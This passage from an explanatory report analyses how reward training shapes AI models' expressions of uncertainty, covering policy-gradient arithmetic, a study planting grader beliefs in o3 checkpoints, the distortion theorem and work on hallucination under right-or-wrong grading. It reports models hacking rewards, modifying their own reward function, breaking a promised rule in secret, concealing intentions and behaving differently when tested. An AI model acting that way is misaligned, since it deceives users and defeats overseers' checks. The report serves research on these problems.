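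If he is right, we have to predict what happens to uncertainty reports from the training update rather than from what a reward-maximiser would write. The calculation below applies the standard policy-gradient rule to the coding agent. It was derived for this report and is not a published result.

Let the agent write a patch and then either add a doubt, with probability 0.2, or stop. The reward depends only on the patch. Now consider one particular patch, with an advantage of A. Each sample that includes the doubt pushes the model's tendency to add one up by 0.8·A, and each sample without it pushes the tendency down by 0.2·A. (The tendency here is the logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability.) In ten samples of this patch, on average two include the doubt and eight don't, so the total push is

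2 × 0.8·A − 8 × 0.2·A = 0

The two terms cancel in the same way for any probability q, since q(1 − q)·A − (1 − q)q·A = 0. They also cancel for any A, so the result holds separately for good patches and bad ones.

Training that ignores reports of uncertainty therefore doesn't by itself make them rarer, whereas a worker in the economic model would stop writing them if they took any effort. The reports stay as earlier training left them, including any errors. If training raises the share of patches that pass from 40 to 70 per cent and the agent still writes "60 per cent sure", it has gone from overconfident to underconfident.

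A doubt that comes before the patch can affect the patch, and this changes the result. The expected push on the tendency to express it is

q(1 − q) × (average score with the doubt − average score without it)

With q = 0.2 and average scores of 0.5 and 0.7, this is 0.16 × (−0.2) = −0.032, so training makes the doubt rarer. If the doubt instead leads the agent to run another test and fix a mistake, the difference in scores is positive and training makes the doubt more common. An agent could therefore learn to question itself while working without learning whether to tell the user about its doubts.

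The two averages compare continuations of the same preceding text, so training discourages an early doubt if writing it makes the rest of the output worse, for instance because the agent gives up sooner. Doubts also tend to appear on hard problems, where scores are low anyway, but that alone does not discourage them.

These results are averages, and real training uses small samples. In a group of eight patches where two pass, the only two submitted with doubts might happen to be the two that pass, and that update would make doubts more common. These chance effects favor neither direction on average, but over a long run they could still make a habit somewhat more or less common. If the habit becomes very rare, it hardly appears in the samples, so training has little to reinforce.

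Many algorithms, including GRPO, also clip updates, ignoring the part that would change a word's probability too much at once. Clipping limits increases and decreases at different points, so they may not cancel exactly. The calculation also leaves out how training on the patch affects the doubt through the weights they share.

### When a model does respond to the grader

Turner's argument that reward need not become a model's goal leaves open the possibility that it sometimes will. In a follow-up, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he says he now thinks this is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models have already learned about reward when reinforcement learning begins. He still expects that it won't happen spontaneously, and cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000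 trials. One reply argues that models like OpenAI's o3 are still closer than earlier ones to wanting to "solve the task", in a sense nearer to what training scores than to what people intend.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They used several checkpoints (saved versions) from a capabilities-focused o3 training run, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented articles and textbooks. One copy's documents described graders that reward a certain coding style and a user or developer who prefers the opposite style. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. Comparing the copies' behaviour shows whether the model follows the grader's preference or that of the user or developer.

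The later checkpoints favoured the grader more than the early ones did. The differences stayed small when the documents put the other authorities in conflict with each other. To check the method, the researchers applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its reward. On one coding feature, the gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for this version and 33 for the unmodified model.

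They then tested honesty instead of coding style. Some documents implied that graders reward completing a task at all costs, including by secretly breaking a rule, while others implied that graders reward honestly admitting failure. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for the task. The choice of documents affected the late checkpoint's honesty far more than the early checkpoint's.

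This makes the economists' picture more accurate for that model than Turner's argument would suggest, and increasingly so as training went on. The fact that reports with no effect on reward produce no update is less reassuring for such a model. It might omit a warning because it believes graders generally prefer a finished task, even if warnings have no effect on its actual reward or increase it. The evidence comes from one training run without safety training, and the researchers planted the beliefs, so it shows that reinforcement learning can have this effect but not how strong the effect is in released models.

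### Spillover through shared weights

Training a model to write better patches may change how it reports doubts, even if the model doesn't respond to its grader in this way. In the 1991 model, such side effects depend on C12, which measures how work on one task changes the cost of another. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) compares these cost dependencies with limits on which combinations of qualities a model's output can have. Training creates a more direct link because the same weights produce both the patch and the warning, so an update that makes one more probable usually changes the probability of the other.

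For a small update, the size of this spillover depends on the overlap between the direction in weight space that makes the patch more probable and the direction that makes the warning more probable. Reinforcing the patch makes the warning more common if the two directions point partly the same way, and rarer if they point partly in opposite ways. Researchers call the collection of these overlaps the neural tangent kernel, and Turner refers to it in discussing which behaviours a network learns easily. As with C12, the sign of the overlap determines whether rewarding one behaviour helps or harms another. But the overlap doesn't arise from fatigue or a limited budget, and it can change as training proceeds.

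Spillover could help. An agent that learns to fix more bugs may also get better at recognising inputs that break code, and so be able to give better warnings.

There is some evidence of harmful spillover. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which training on seemingly harmless shortcuts led to much broader misbehaviour, including models concealing their intentions. It says such behaviour can survive later safety training. A reward that doesn't depend on warnings might therefore still reduce them if it teaches the model to exploit tests. The theory doesn't predict which effect is larger.

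### An agent that its designer can copy

The employer in the economic model sees only noisy results, but an AI developer can record everything the agent writes and every command it runs, repeat a task many times from the same starting point, and restore earlier weights. If the agent never tested an empty file, the developer can see that in the log. Hidden effort is therefore much less of a problem than with a human worker.

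The quality of the work can still be hidden. The developer can't tell from a complete log whether the patch is right in cases that no test covers, or whether "60 per cent sure" reflects the information inside the model. Similarly, the owner of the remodelled house could watch the builder all day and still not know how well the pipes behind the wall would last.

Copying a model also allows comparisons that no employer could make. A school that introduces a bonus can compare groups of teachers, but it can't observe the same teacher in the same year without the bonus. Højmark and colleagues compared two copies that were otherwise the same model, so they could attribute the difference to the documents. A developer could measure spillover similarly, by training one copy on rewards for patches, leaving the other alone and comparing their warnings.

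These advantages shrink if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Højmark and colleagues note that a model may score well on alignment tests because it responds to its grader. Developers also lack a full list of the actions open to the agent, which most principal–agent models assume the principal has. They may discover a shortcut only when a model uses it.

### Is distortion inevitable?

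Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reject the idea that the analogy is loose. They call AI training a precise instance of the multitask problem and claim to prove that any optimised AI agent will put too little effort into qualities that its evaluation doesn't cover. Their main result uses four axioms:

- The quality of an output has at least two dimensions. Call the number N.
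- The evaluation reduces these to a smaller number of dimensions, K.
- The agent's allocation of effort responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a limited budget of effort, B, to divide among the dimensions.

The designer values dimension i at w_i, and the evaluation rewards it at r_i. Wang and Huang assume that the agent behaves as if it gave each dimension the weight

λ·r_i + (1 − λ)·w_i if the evaluation covers it
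(1 − λ)·w_i if it doesn't

λ, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the evaluation, rather than the designer's own goals, drives behaviour. Dividing the agent's weight by w_i gives a "distortion index". The index is 1 − λ for every uncovered dimension and higher for every covered one, because r_i is positive. With a fixed budget and diminishing returns, effort moves away from the uncovered dimensions, leaving the designer worse off than under the ideal allocation.

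Suppose the designer of a coding agent values three qualities equally, λ is 0.5, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. Ideally, the agent would then spend a third of its budget on each.

| Quality | Value to designer | Reward | Distortion index | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing tests | 1 | 6 | 3.5 | 83% |
| Readable code | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 15% |
| Useful warnings | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2% |

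Useful warnings get less than their ideal share, as the theorem predicts. But the example contradicts one of the paper's corollaries, which states that a covered quality gets more than its ideal share whenever its reward exceeds its value. Readable code has a reward of 2 and a value of 1, yet it gets less than half its ideal share because passing tests has an even larger reward. Wang and Huang recommend calculating the index before deployment to see where an agent will do too much or too little. But with a fixed budget, only relative weights matter, so an index above 1 doesn't reliably indicate too much.

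The budget axiom is plausible because no computer has unlimited capacity. The model built on it also assumes that each quality depends only on the effort devoted to it, so all qualities compete for effort. This assumption fits checking large files reasonably well, but it fits poorly when an agent only has to add a sentence about a doubt it already has. Wang and Huang acknowledge that uncovered qualities can "free-ride" on work that also serves covered ones. They say, without deriving it, that some underinvestment would remain unless the two were perfectly correlated. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, paying for one task can increase effort on an unpaid one if the tasks are complements.

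The evaluation axiom also has a gap. According to the paper, the axiom places no restriction on how the evaluation reduces N dimensions to K, but a single number can reflect every dimension. If the reward were the designer's total value, the sum of w_i times each quality, K would be 1 and the agent's best allocation would be the ideal one. Distortion follows only from the further assumption, introduced with the weights, that some qualities earn no reward. Wang and Huang reply to a similar objection that a single score lets the agent improve in only one direction, but that is enough if the direction is the one that increases the designer's total value. There is good reason to expect distortion in practice, because nobody knows how to build such a reward for most tasks, but it isn't a mathematical consequence of having fewer scores than qualities.

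The claim that distortion is inevitable also depends largely on the paper's assumption that λ is positive. If λ were 0, the agent would share the designer's priorities and the distortion would disappear. The paper suggests estimating λ by comparing behaviour with and without evaluation. This would detect a model that responds to its grader, like the late o3 checkpoint. But if a biased reward had already shaped a policy that now behaves the same way whether or not it is graded, the estimate would be zero, however distorted the behaviour.

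A second theorem, about agents with many tools, adds the assumption that pairs of interacting tools create new ways for work to go wrong. If a fifth of all pairs interact, ten tools give at least 19 dimensions of quality and forty tools give at least 196. An evaluation with one check per tool would then cover at most 53 per cent of the dimensions for ten tools and 20 per cent for forty. This is a plausible worry about coding agents, but the paper bases its claim that the harm grows as coverage falls on the first theorem, which proves only that there is some harm. The uncovered dimensions also may not be the important ones.

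Wang and Huang predict that giving the same model more tools will make its work worse on the qualities nobody evaluates. They report no experiments and leave the testing to future controlled experiments that send requests to a model through its API. Because the model would already be trained, such experiments could change its tools and what the prompt says about evaluation, but not the reward used in training. To test whether leaving warnings out of the reward makes them rarer, researchers would have to train copies of one model on different rewards.

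## Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

When the coding agent hands over an explanation instead of a patch, it scores zero, the same as for a failed patch. A model that answers "I don't know" to a factual question usually scores zero too. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that this helps explain why models still hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods with confidence. The four authors, three of whom have worked at OpenAI, had published an earlier version as a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

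Their argument has three premises:

- Under binary grading, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, any answer with a chance of being right beats abstaining.
- Most of the leading benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, use binary grading.
- Developers select models, and the methods for training them, largely by their benchmark scores.

If all three premises hold, development favours models that guess. The first follows from simple mathematics, and the second rests on a small survey. The third is plausible, but there is little evidence for it.

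### Errors that come before any grading

Pretrained models produce falsehoods before anyone grades them. Suppose that 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model fitted to this text should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the text has no errors and contains many admissions of ignorance. The share of facts seen once matters because it can be used to estimate how often a new question will concern a fact the text never mentioned, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Nothing about a person reveals their birthday, so the model can't work out the missing ones. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because the text repeats them often. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities are calibrated in a weak sense, which pretraining encourages. A model that always said "I don't know" would avoid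 these errors, but it would predict text very badly. Grading doesn't cause these initial errors, but it can affect what later training does about them.

### What a guess is worth

The first premise has a short proof. Every question has at least one response that earns 1, and abstaining always earns 0. Whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, at least one response must have some chance of being right, so its expected score is higher than the score for abstaining.

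On an exam with 100 four-option questions, a model that knows 60 of the answers and has no idea about the rest scores 60 if it leaves the rest blank and averages 70 if it guesses at random. A weaker model that knows only 55 answers but guesses the rest would average about 66, so it would outrank the first model if the first model abstained.

Right-or-wrong grading ranks a model that guesses above an otherwise identical one that says it doesn't know, even when guessing adds little to the score. A guess at an unknown birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing a thousand of them adds, on average, fewer than three points to the score and about 997 false answers to the output.

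The traditional remedy is to deduct points for errors. Let L be the penalty for a wrong answer, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for abstaining. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p)·L

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which rearranges to

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the threshold t. For a model that is 30 per cent sure of its answer, the numbers are:

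| Penalty (L) | Threshold (t) | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 | Abstain |
| 3 | 75% | 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | 0.3 − 6.3 = −6.0 | Abstain |

Any penalty above 0.43 is enough to make this model abstain. (The preprint pairs the 75 per cent threshold with a penalty of 2. That is a slip, since a penalty of 2 gives a threshold of 67 per cent, and the *Nature* version has the correct figure of 3.)

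A grader can give t points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer, instead of deducting points for errors. With t = 0.75, the model above would earn an expected 0.3 points by answering and a certain 0.75 by abstaining. The two schemes differ only in how the scores are shifted and scaled, so choosing between them does not affect training with GRPO. Kalai and colleagues prefer the abstention reward in prompts because it is easier to understand.

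Both schemes rely on the model estimating p accurately. Suppose the penalty is 3 and a model puts its chance of being right at 80 per cent when it is really 60 per cent. Its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so it answers, but its actual average is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. A penalty encourages a model to abstain when its estimate of p is low, but doesn't help it correct an estimate that is too high.

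### How the leading benchmarks grade

For the second premise, Kalai and colleagues examined four prominent leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025. Two of them, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing benchmarks. The other two belong to single benchmarks, SWE-bench for software and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) for expert-level questions. Together they use ten:

| Benchmark | How it decides the score | Credit for "I don't know" |
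|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Multiple-choice answer | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Multiple-choice or exact match | None |
| MATH (hardest level), Omni-MATH | Match with a reference answer | None |
| HLE | Multiple-choice or match with a reference answer | None |
| IFEval | Automatic check that the text follows instructions | None |
| SWE-bench | Patch passes the tests | None |
| WildBench | Another model's rating from 1 to 10 | Some |

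Even WildBench may favour guessing. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem scores 3 or 4, and "I don't know" could well fit that description. A fair response with factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6.

Several of these benchmarks use a language model to grade the answers. These models sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics, so a bluff's expected score can be higher than its chance of being correct.

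The survey's main finding is hard to dispute, because anyone can look up how a public benchmark computes its score. The bigger concern is that the survey is small and may not be representative. HELM contains hundreds of other evaluations, and some of them accept that a question can't be answered. For example, a test of social bias called BBQ asks who probably planted a bomb when the text says only that a Christian and a Muslim ran from the scene. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. The survey also can't cover the private tests that developers run before a release, which may influence their decisions more than a public leaderboard does.

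### Telling the model how it will be scored

Exams for people have long penalised wrong answers. India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams have done so, as did earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. Candidates know the rules in advance and can decide when a guess is worthwhile. Language model benchmarks that penalise errors have usually applied the penalty during scoring, without mentioning it in the question.

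A hidden penalty forces the benchmark's designers to penalise all errors equally, and no penalty is obviously the right size. OpenAI's guidelines for its models say only that a right answer is better than no answer, which is better than a wrong one. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, gives the example of a wrong birthday, which is usually harmless but could cause harm if a hospital needs the date to verify a patient's treatment.

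Kalai and colleagues propose open-rubric questions, which include the scoring rules for errors and abstentions in the prompt. For example, a right answer might earn 1 point, an admission of ignorance 0.75 and a wrong answer nothing. The same question can then be repeated under different scoring rules. When the penalty for errors is hidden, a cautious model outscores a bold one only if the designers set the penalty high enough. When the penalty is stated, a single model can do best at every level by adjusting to it.

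Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioural calibration in the preprint. An evaluator can check it without asking the model to state a probability, by raising the threshold and seeing whether the model gives fewer wrong answers.

Two small OpenAI models show how much the instructions can matter. Kalai and colleagues gave both of them SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first without any scoring rule and then with an instruction to make their best guess:

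| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, with instruction to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, with instruction to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When given only the questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy in the first comparison was due to caution rather than less knowledge.

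GPT-5-mini's caution was also justified. The instruction led it to answer an additional 62 per cent or so of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only about 6 percentage points. Roughly 9 per cent of the extra answers were right, compared with 43 per cent of the answers it gave without the instruction.

### The consistency experiment

The main experiment asked whether a developer who follows the scores would adopt a method that reduces hallucination. It used four models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. (The guide to the published code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, lists GPT-5.2 where the article has GPT-5.)

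The method was a consistency check in which each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, independently, and then judged whether its answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. The researchers ran the check with and without a rubric in the prompt. Each cell below gives the average score without the check, then with it.

| Model | No rubric stated, penalty 0 | No rubric stated, penalty 1 | Open rubric, penalty 0 | Open rubric, penalty 1 |
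|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy. The check lowers it for every model but removes far more wrong answers than right ones. With a penalty of 1, a model's score is its share of right answers minus its share of wrong ones, so readers can calculate the share of wrong answers from the first two columns. For GPT-5, wrong answers fall from about 44 to 14 per cent of the questions, while right answers fall from 49 to 42 per cent. A developer looking only at accuracy would see a loss of 7 points and reject the method.

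Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics encourage developers to adopt the check while accuracy scoring discourages it, but the numbers support a narrower claim. In the second column, a penalty of 1 is enough to make the check worthwhile, even if the model isn't told about the penalty. Stating the penalty makes the check less valuable for three of the four models (for GPT-5, the gain falls from 0.23 to 0.12), because they already abstain more when they know the rule.

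The third column uses a different method because abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty. The researchers instead had the model choose the better of its two answers. Unsurprisingly, a second attempt helps with guessing, and a developer who knew that a benchmark used plain accuracy could do the same without an open rubric. The open rubric is useful mainly because a model can respond to it. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the stated threshold rose.

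The four models still abstained far too rarely. Without the check, all of them had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the prompt stated the rule. Answering "I don't know" to every question would have earned a higher score, zero. A negative score means that a model answered correctly fewer than 75 per cent of the questions it attempted at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90 per cent at a penalty of 9.

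Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. That is probably the main explanation, though a model that had accurate confidence but applied the rule badly would get the same result in this experiment.

The consistency check doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a model that has learned a false date will often give it twice and pass the check. Estimated from the rounded figures for prompts without a rubric, the scores with the check at a penalty of 3 would be about 0.34 for Gemini 3 Pro, zero for GPT-5, −0.09 for Grok 4 and −0.26 for Claude Opus 4.5.

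### A doubt stated beside the answer

Suppose a model replies "10 September, but I'm guessing." Saying that it's guessing doesn't change its score, just as the coding agent's note about empty files didn't. The proof that guessing is optimal compares answering with abstaining, so it gives no basis for predicting whether a model that answers will also say it's guessing.

Right-or-wrong grading can explain why a model names a date, but not why it sounds certain. This gap is significant because a hallucination is supposed to be a *confident* falsehood. The certainty needs another explanation, such as human raters who prefer an assured tone or habits of phrasing picked up from the training text.

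The gap also suggests that a developer worried about its benchmark scores could still improve its model by training it to answer every question and say how sure it is, which would lose almost nothing under binary grading. For the coding agent, this would often be better than abstaining. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, an agent that is 60 per cent sure of its patch should withhold it, since its expected score is 0.6 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.6. But most users would rather have the patch, with a note that the bug report didn't cover empty files, than have nothing.

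Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting responses into right, wrong and abstaining is crude, and that a model can also convey uncertainty by hedging, leaving out a doubtful detail or asking a question. They are less favourable to stated probabilities, partly because saying "I'm 1/365 certain" about someone's birthday sounds unnatural.

HLE also measures stated confidence, as a secondary figure. Most models had calibration errors above 70 per cent when Kalai and colleagues checked. They object that a model could hallucinate constantly and still have a calibration error of zero, by giving only wrong answers and stating 0 per cent confidence in each. But an answer labelled as certainly wrong is hardly a confident falsehood. Their better point is that some users ignore such labels, in which case withholding the answer is safer.

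### From benchmark scores to training

The argument depends most on its third premise, which has the least evidence. Kalai and colleagues write that developers effectively optimise benchmark scores throughout development, including in their choice of data and algorithms. But they don't measure how much a benchmark's scoring rule changes the resulting models. Their experiment varies prompts and scores and doesn't train any models.

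OpenAI's own summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), says that scoring by accuracy motivates developers to build models that guess, but that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the preprint.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) makes a related criticism that Kalai and colleagues name two possible causes of invented answers, missing knowledge and training that rewards answering, without separating them empirically. Naboulsi's own study found far more invented references in models after post-training, but Naboulsi concludes that showing that the reward caused this increase would require changing the reward during training.

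Some of Kalai and colleagues' own data suggest that developers can resist the pressure from accuracy scores. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it declined to answer 63 per cent of SimpleQA questions and so had lower accuracy than the older o4-mini. In the table above, Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of these questions without any instruction to be careful.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives binary grading a more direct route into a model, since the grade is then the training reward itself. The policy-gradient formula from the previous section shows how strong the effect should be. Let the model abstain with probability 0.2. The expected push on its tendency to abstain is

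0.2 × 0.8 × (0 − chance that a guess is right)

When a guess is right 30 per cent of the time, this is −0.048. For a birthday the model has never seen, it is −0.0004, about a hundred times weaker. GRPO gives rare successes more weight, but when all eight answers in a group are guesses at the birthday, there is a 98 per cent chance that none is right and the group produces no update. Developers who keep only problems of medium difficulty would drop the birthday question.

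In the proof, a perfectly rational test-taker guesses whenever it has any chance of success. By contrast, training with binary rewards discourages abstention mainly on questions the model can sometimes answer, and has little effect on questions it has almost no chance of getting right. But the model uses the same weights for both kinds of question, so a habit of answering learned on the first kind may spread to the second. How far it spreads has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the theory.

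Developers also choose their own training rewards, so they can penalise errors without waiting for benchmarks to change. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that models respond to such changes, reporting that adjusting the reward for "I don't know" directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. But making a model more cautious puts its developer at a disadvantage on benchmarks, because the model loses accuracy points that competitors keep.

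### When nobody states a penalty

Users seldom tell a model how serious an error would be for them. Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary questions without a rubric are closer to actual use.

An open-rubric score therefore may not show how a model behaves when the prompt doesn't state the grading rule. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini gave wrong answers 76.7 and 79.3 per cent of the time. A user who simply asked the questions would have received wrong answers 20.8 per cent of the time from GPT-5-mini and 76.8 per cent from o4-mini. A developer could in principle train a model to abstain perfectly whenever a prompt mentions a penalty and to guess the rest of the time. The model would do very well on an open-rubric benchmark, but its users would notice no improvement.

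A benchmark for everyday behaviour therefore still needs ordinary questions with a hidden penalty, and someone must again decide how large that penalty should be. Open rubrics would be more useful where someone other than the user can set the confidence threshold. The preprint mentions putting it in the system message, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before any user arrives. For example, a hospital could require 90 per cent confidence, while a quiz app could set no minimum.

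### Which benchmarks penalise errors

Tests specifically for hallucination already existed when the preprint appeared, but Stanford's 2025 AI Index reported that they had not come into wide use. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main benchmarks are scored instead of adding more hallucination tests. They suggest SWE-bench as one candidate.

Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so guessing is worthwhile only when the model is more than 50 per cent confident. Kalai and colleagues consider this score an improvement on plain accuracy, though one threshold can't suit every use.

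The evaluation company Artificial Analysis made a different change to its index of coding agents in August 2026. According to Naboulsi, on Terminal-Bench, one of the index's benchmarks, the company now gives zero to attempts it finds to be reward hacking, such as fetching a reference solution from the web. An agent caught cheating therefore gains nothing, but it still scores no worse than one that reports it couldn't do the task.

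Artificial Analysis also runs a knowledge benchmark, AA-Omniscience, that reports a hallucination rate alongside accuracy. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right. According to the website Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, set a record with 57 per cent accuracy but had a hallucination rate of 86 per cent, which means it answered about 37 per cent of all questions wrongly. Its score would be 0.20 on Anthropic's net score, but −0.54 with a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, which is lower than the zero a model would get for never answering.

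## What reward training has done to models' expressions of doubt

GPT-5.5's hallucination rate doesn't show how reward training affected the model, because there is no otherwise identical copy trained on a different reward to compare it with. The best evidence about causes comes from a few studies that trained such copies of small open models. More often, researchers compare one model before and after a stage of training, but a stage usually changes the examples and prompts as well as the reward. Comparisons between different companies' finished models are the easiest to make but provide the weakest evidence about causes.

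### Calibration before and after post-training

The best-known comparison, in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, is now mainly of historical interest. It measured the model's calibration before and after post-training, meaning everything that follows pretraining. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the pretrained model gave to its answers closely matched how often those answers were right, but the match was much worse after post-training. Researchers still cite this result as evidence that RLHF makes models overconfident, for example in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024). But OpenAI's post-training used both example answers and rewards, so the comparison can't separate their effects. It also tested the model's internal probability for a letter such as "B", rather than anything the model told a user.

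*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares versions of Mistral-7B from three stages of training. The researchers measured confidence by how a model spread its probability over answers with different meanings. On this measure, the pretrained model and a version trained further on example answers were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, which also went through direct preference optimization (DPO), was significantly miscalibrated. DPO trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

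The paper's explanation is that the first two kinds of training use a loss that is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Preference training and right-or-wrong rewards lack this property. Suppose that answer A has a 60 per cent chance of being right and answer B a 40 per cent chance. A model that gives A and B in those proportions scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while one that always gives A scores 0.6. Training therefore moves probability towards A until the model looks certain, giving A every time it is asked. The terms "penalty" and "neglect" don't describe this well, because they concern what the model reports, whereas here the reward distorts the internal signal that a report would draw on.

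The distortion seems to be partly reversible. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) improved the calibration of a DPO-trained version of OLMo 2 7B with temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's raw scores by one constant before turning them into probabilities. A single constant can't add information about individual questions, so DPO had probably exaggerated the model's confidence but still left it more confident on easy questions than on hard ones. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used small pretrained models to correct the confidence of larger post-trained ones. Using the pretrained Gemma 3 12B reduced GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2 to 7.0 per cent.

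Other evidence suggests that post-training can improve how models handle uncertainty. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared pretrained and post-trained versions of Qwen3. The post-trained versions had lower calibration error and were better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones, at different model sizes and with all three methods of measuring confidence. This may be partly because pretrained models are bad at following instructions, including instructions to state their confidence. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that RLHF and DPO have reduced some hallucinations, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

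Training on examples can change a model's confidence without any reward. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested how well several confidence scores identified a model's bad answers before and after such training, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, the result for average word probability rose from 0.06 to 0.35, while the result for another score fell from 0.09 to −0.24, which is worse than chance. Researchers who looked at only one of these scores could have concluded that the training made the model's confidence much more reliable or much less, depending on which score they chose.

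### What raters and reward models prefer

RLHF could discourage doubt more directly if raters mark down hedged answers. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for this in four public datasets of preferred and rejected texts. Hedges such as "I'm not sure" appeared in 5.02 per cent of the rejected texts and 4.47 per cent of the preferred ones, so a text with a hedge had about a 53 per cent chance of having been rejected. The raters did not favour certainty either, since phrases like "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95 against 2.72 per cent).

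This is weak evidence of bias. People and models tend to hedge when they know less, so the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways, and raters are right to reject worse answers.

The reward model trained on these datasets had a much stronger preference. Zhou and colleagues tested it on responses to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the usual method of training reward models, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged openings means that raters are predicted to prefer the plain response 99.7 per cent of the time. This is so much higher than 53 per cent partly because real pairs of texts differ in many ways besides hedging. Another reason is that the test responses were little more than an opening phrase like "I think it's", which is an unusual input for a reward model.

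Leng and colleagues compared pairs of identical responses that differed only in stated confidence. They gave one copy a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other a random score from 0 to 3. The reward models they tested consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when raters had rejected the response. The models therefore penalized expressions of doubt regardless of whether confidence was deserved.

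The reward model in the capital cities test scored plain statements even higher than confident ones. Training on such scores would produce answers that don't mention confidence at all. But users seem to trust those answers as much as confident ones. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the start of an AI's answer to a difficult trivia question. The participants relied on the AI nearly 90 per cent of the time whether its answer was plain or confident, but when it hedged, they chose to look up the answer instead about 90 per cent of the time.

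Released models behaved roughly as these preferences would suggest. Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, questions from a standard multiple-choice test. With an ordinary prompt, only about 5 per cent of answers mentioned confidence. When the prompt asked the models to express their confidence, six of the nine used significantly more confident phrases than hedges, and only 53 per cent of the confidently phrased answers were right. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, the versions without RLHF hedged more than they expressed certainty, and the RLHF versions did the reverse. This is consistent with a penalty on hedging, but the comparison is again between whole stages of training, so it can't isolate the effect of such a penalty.

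### Changing only the reward

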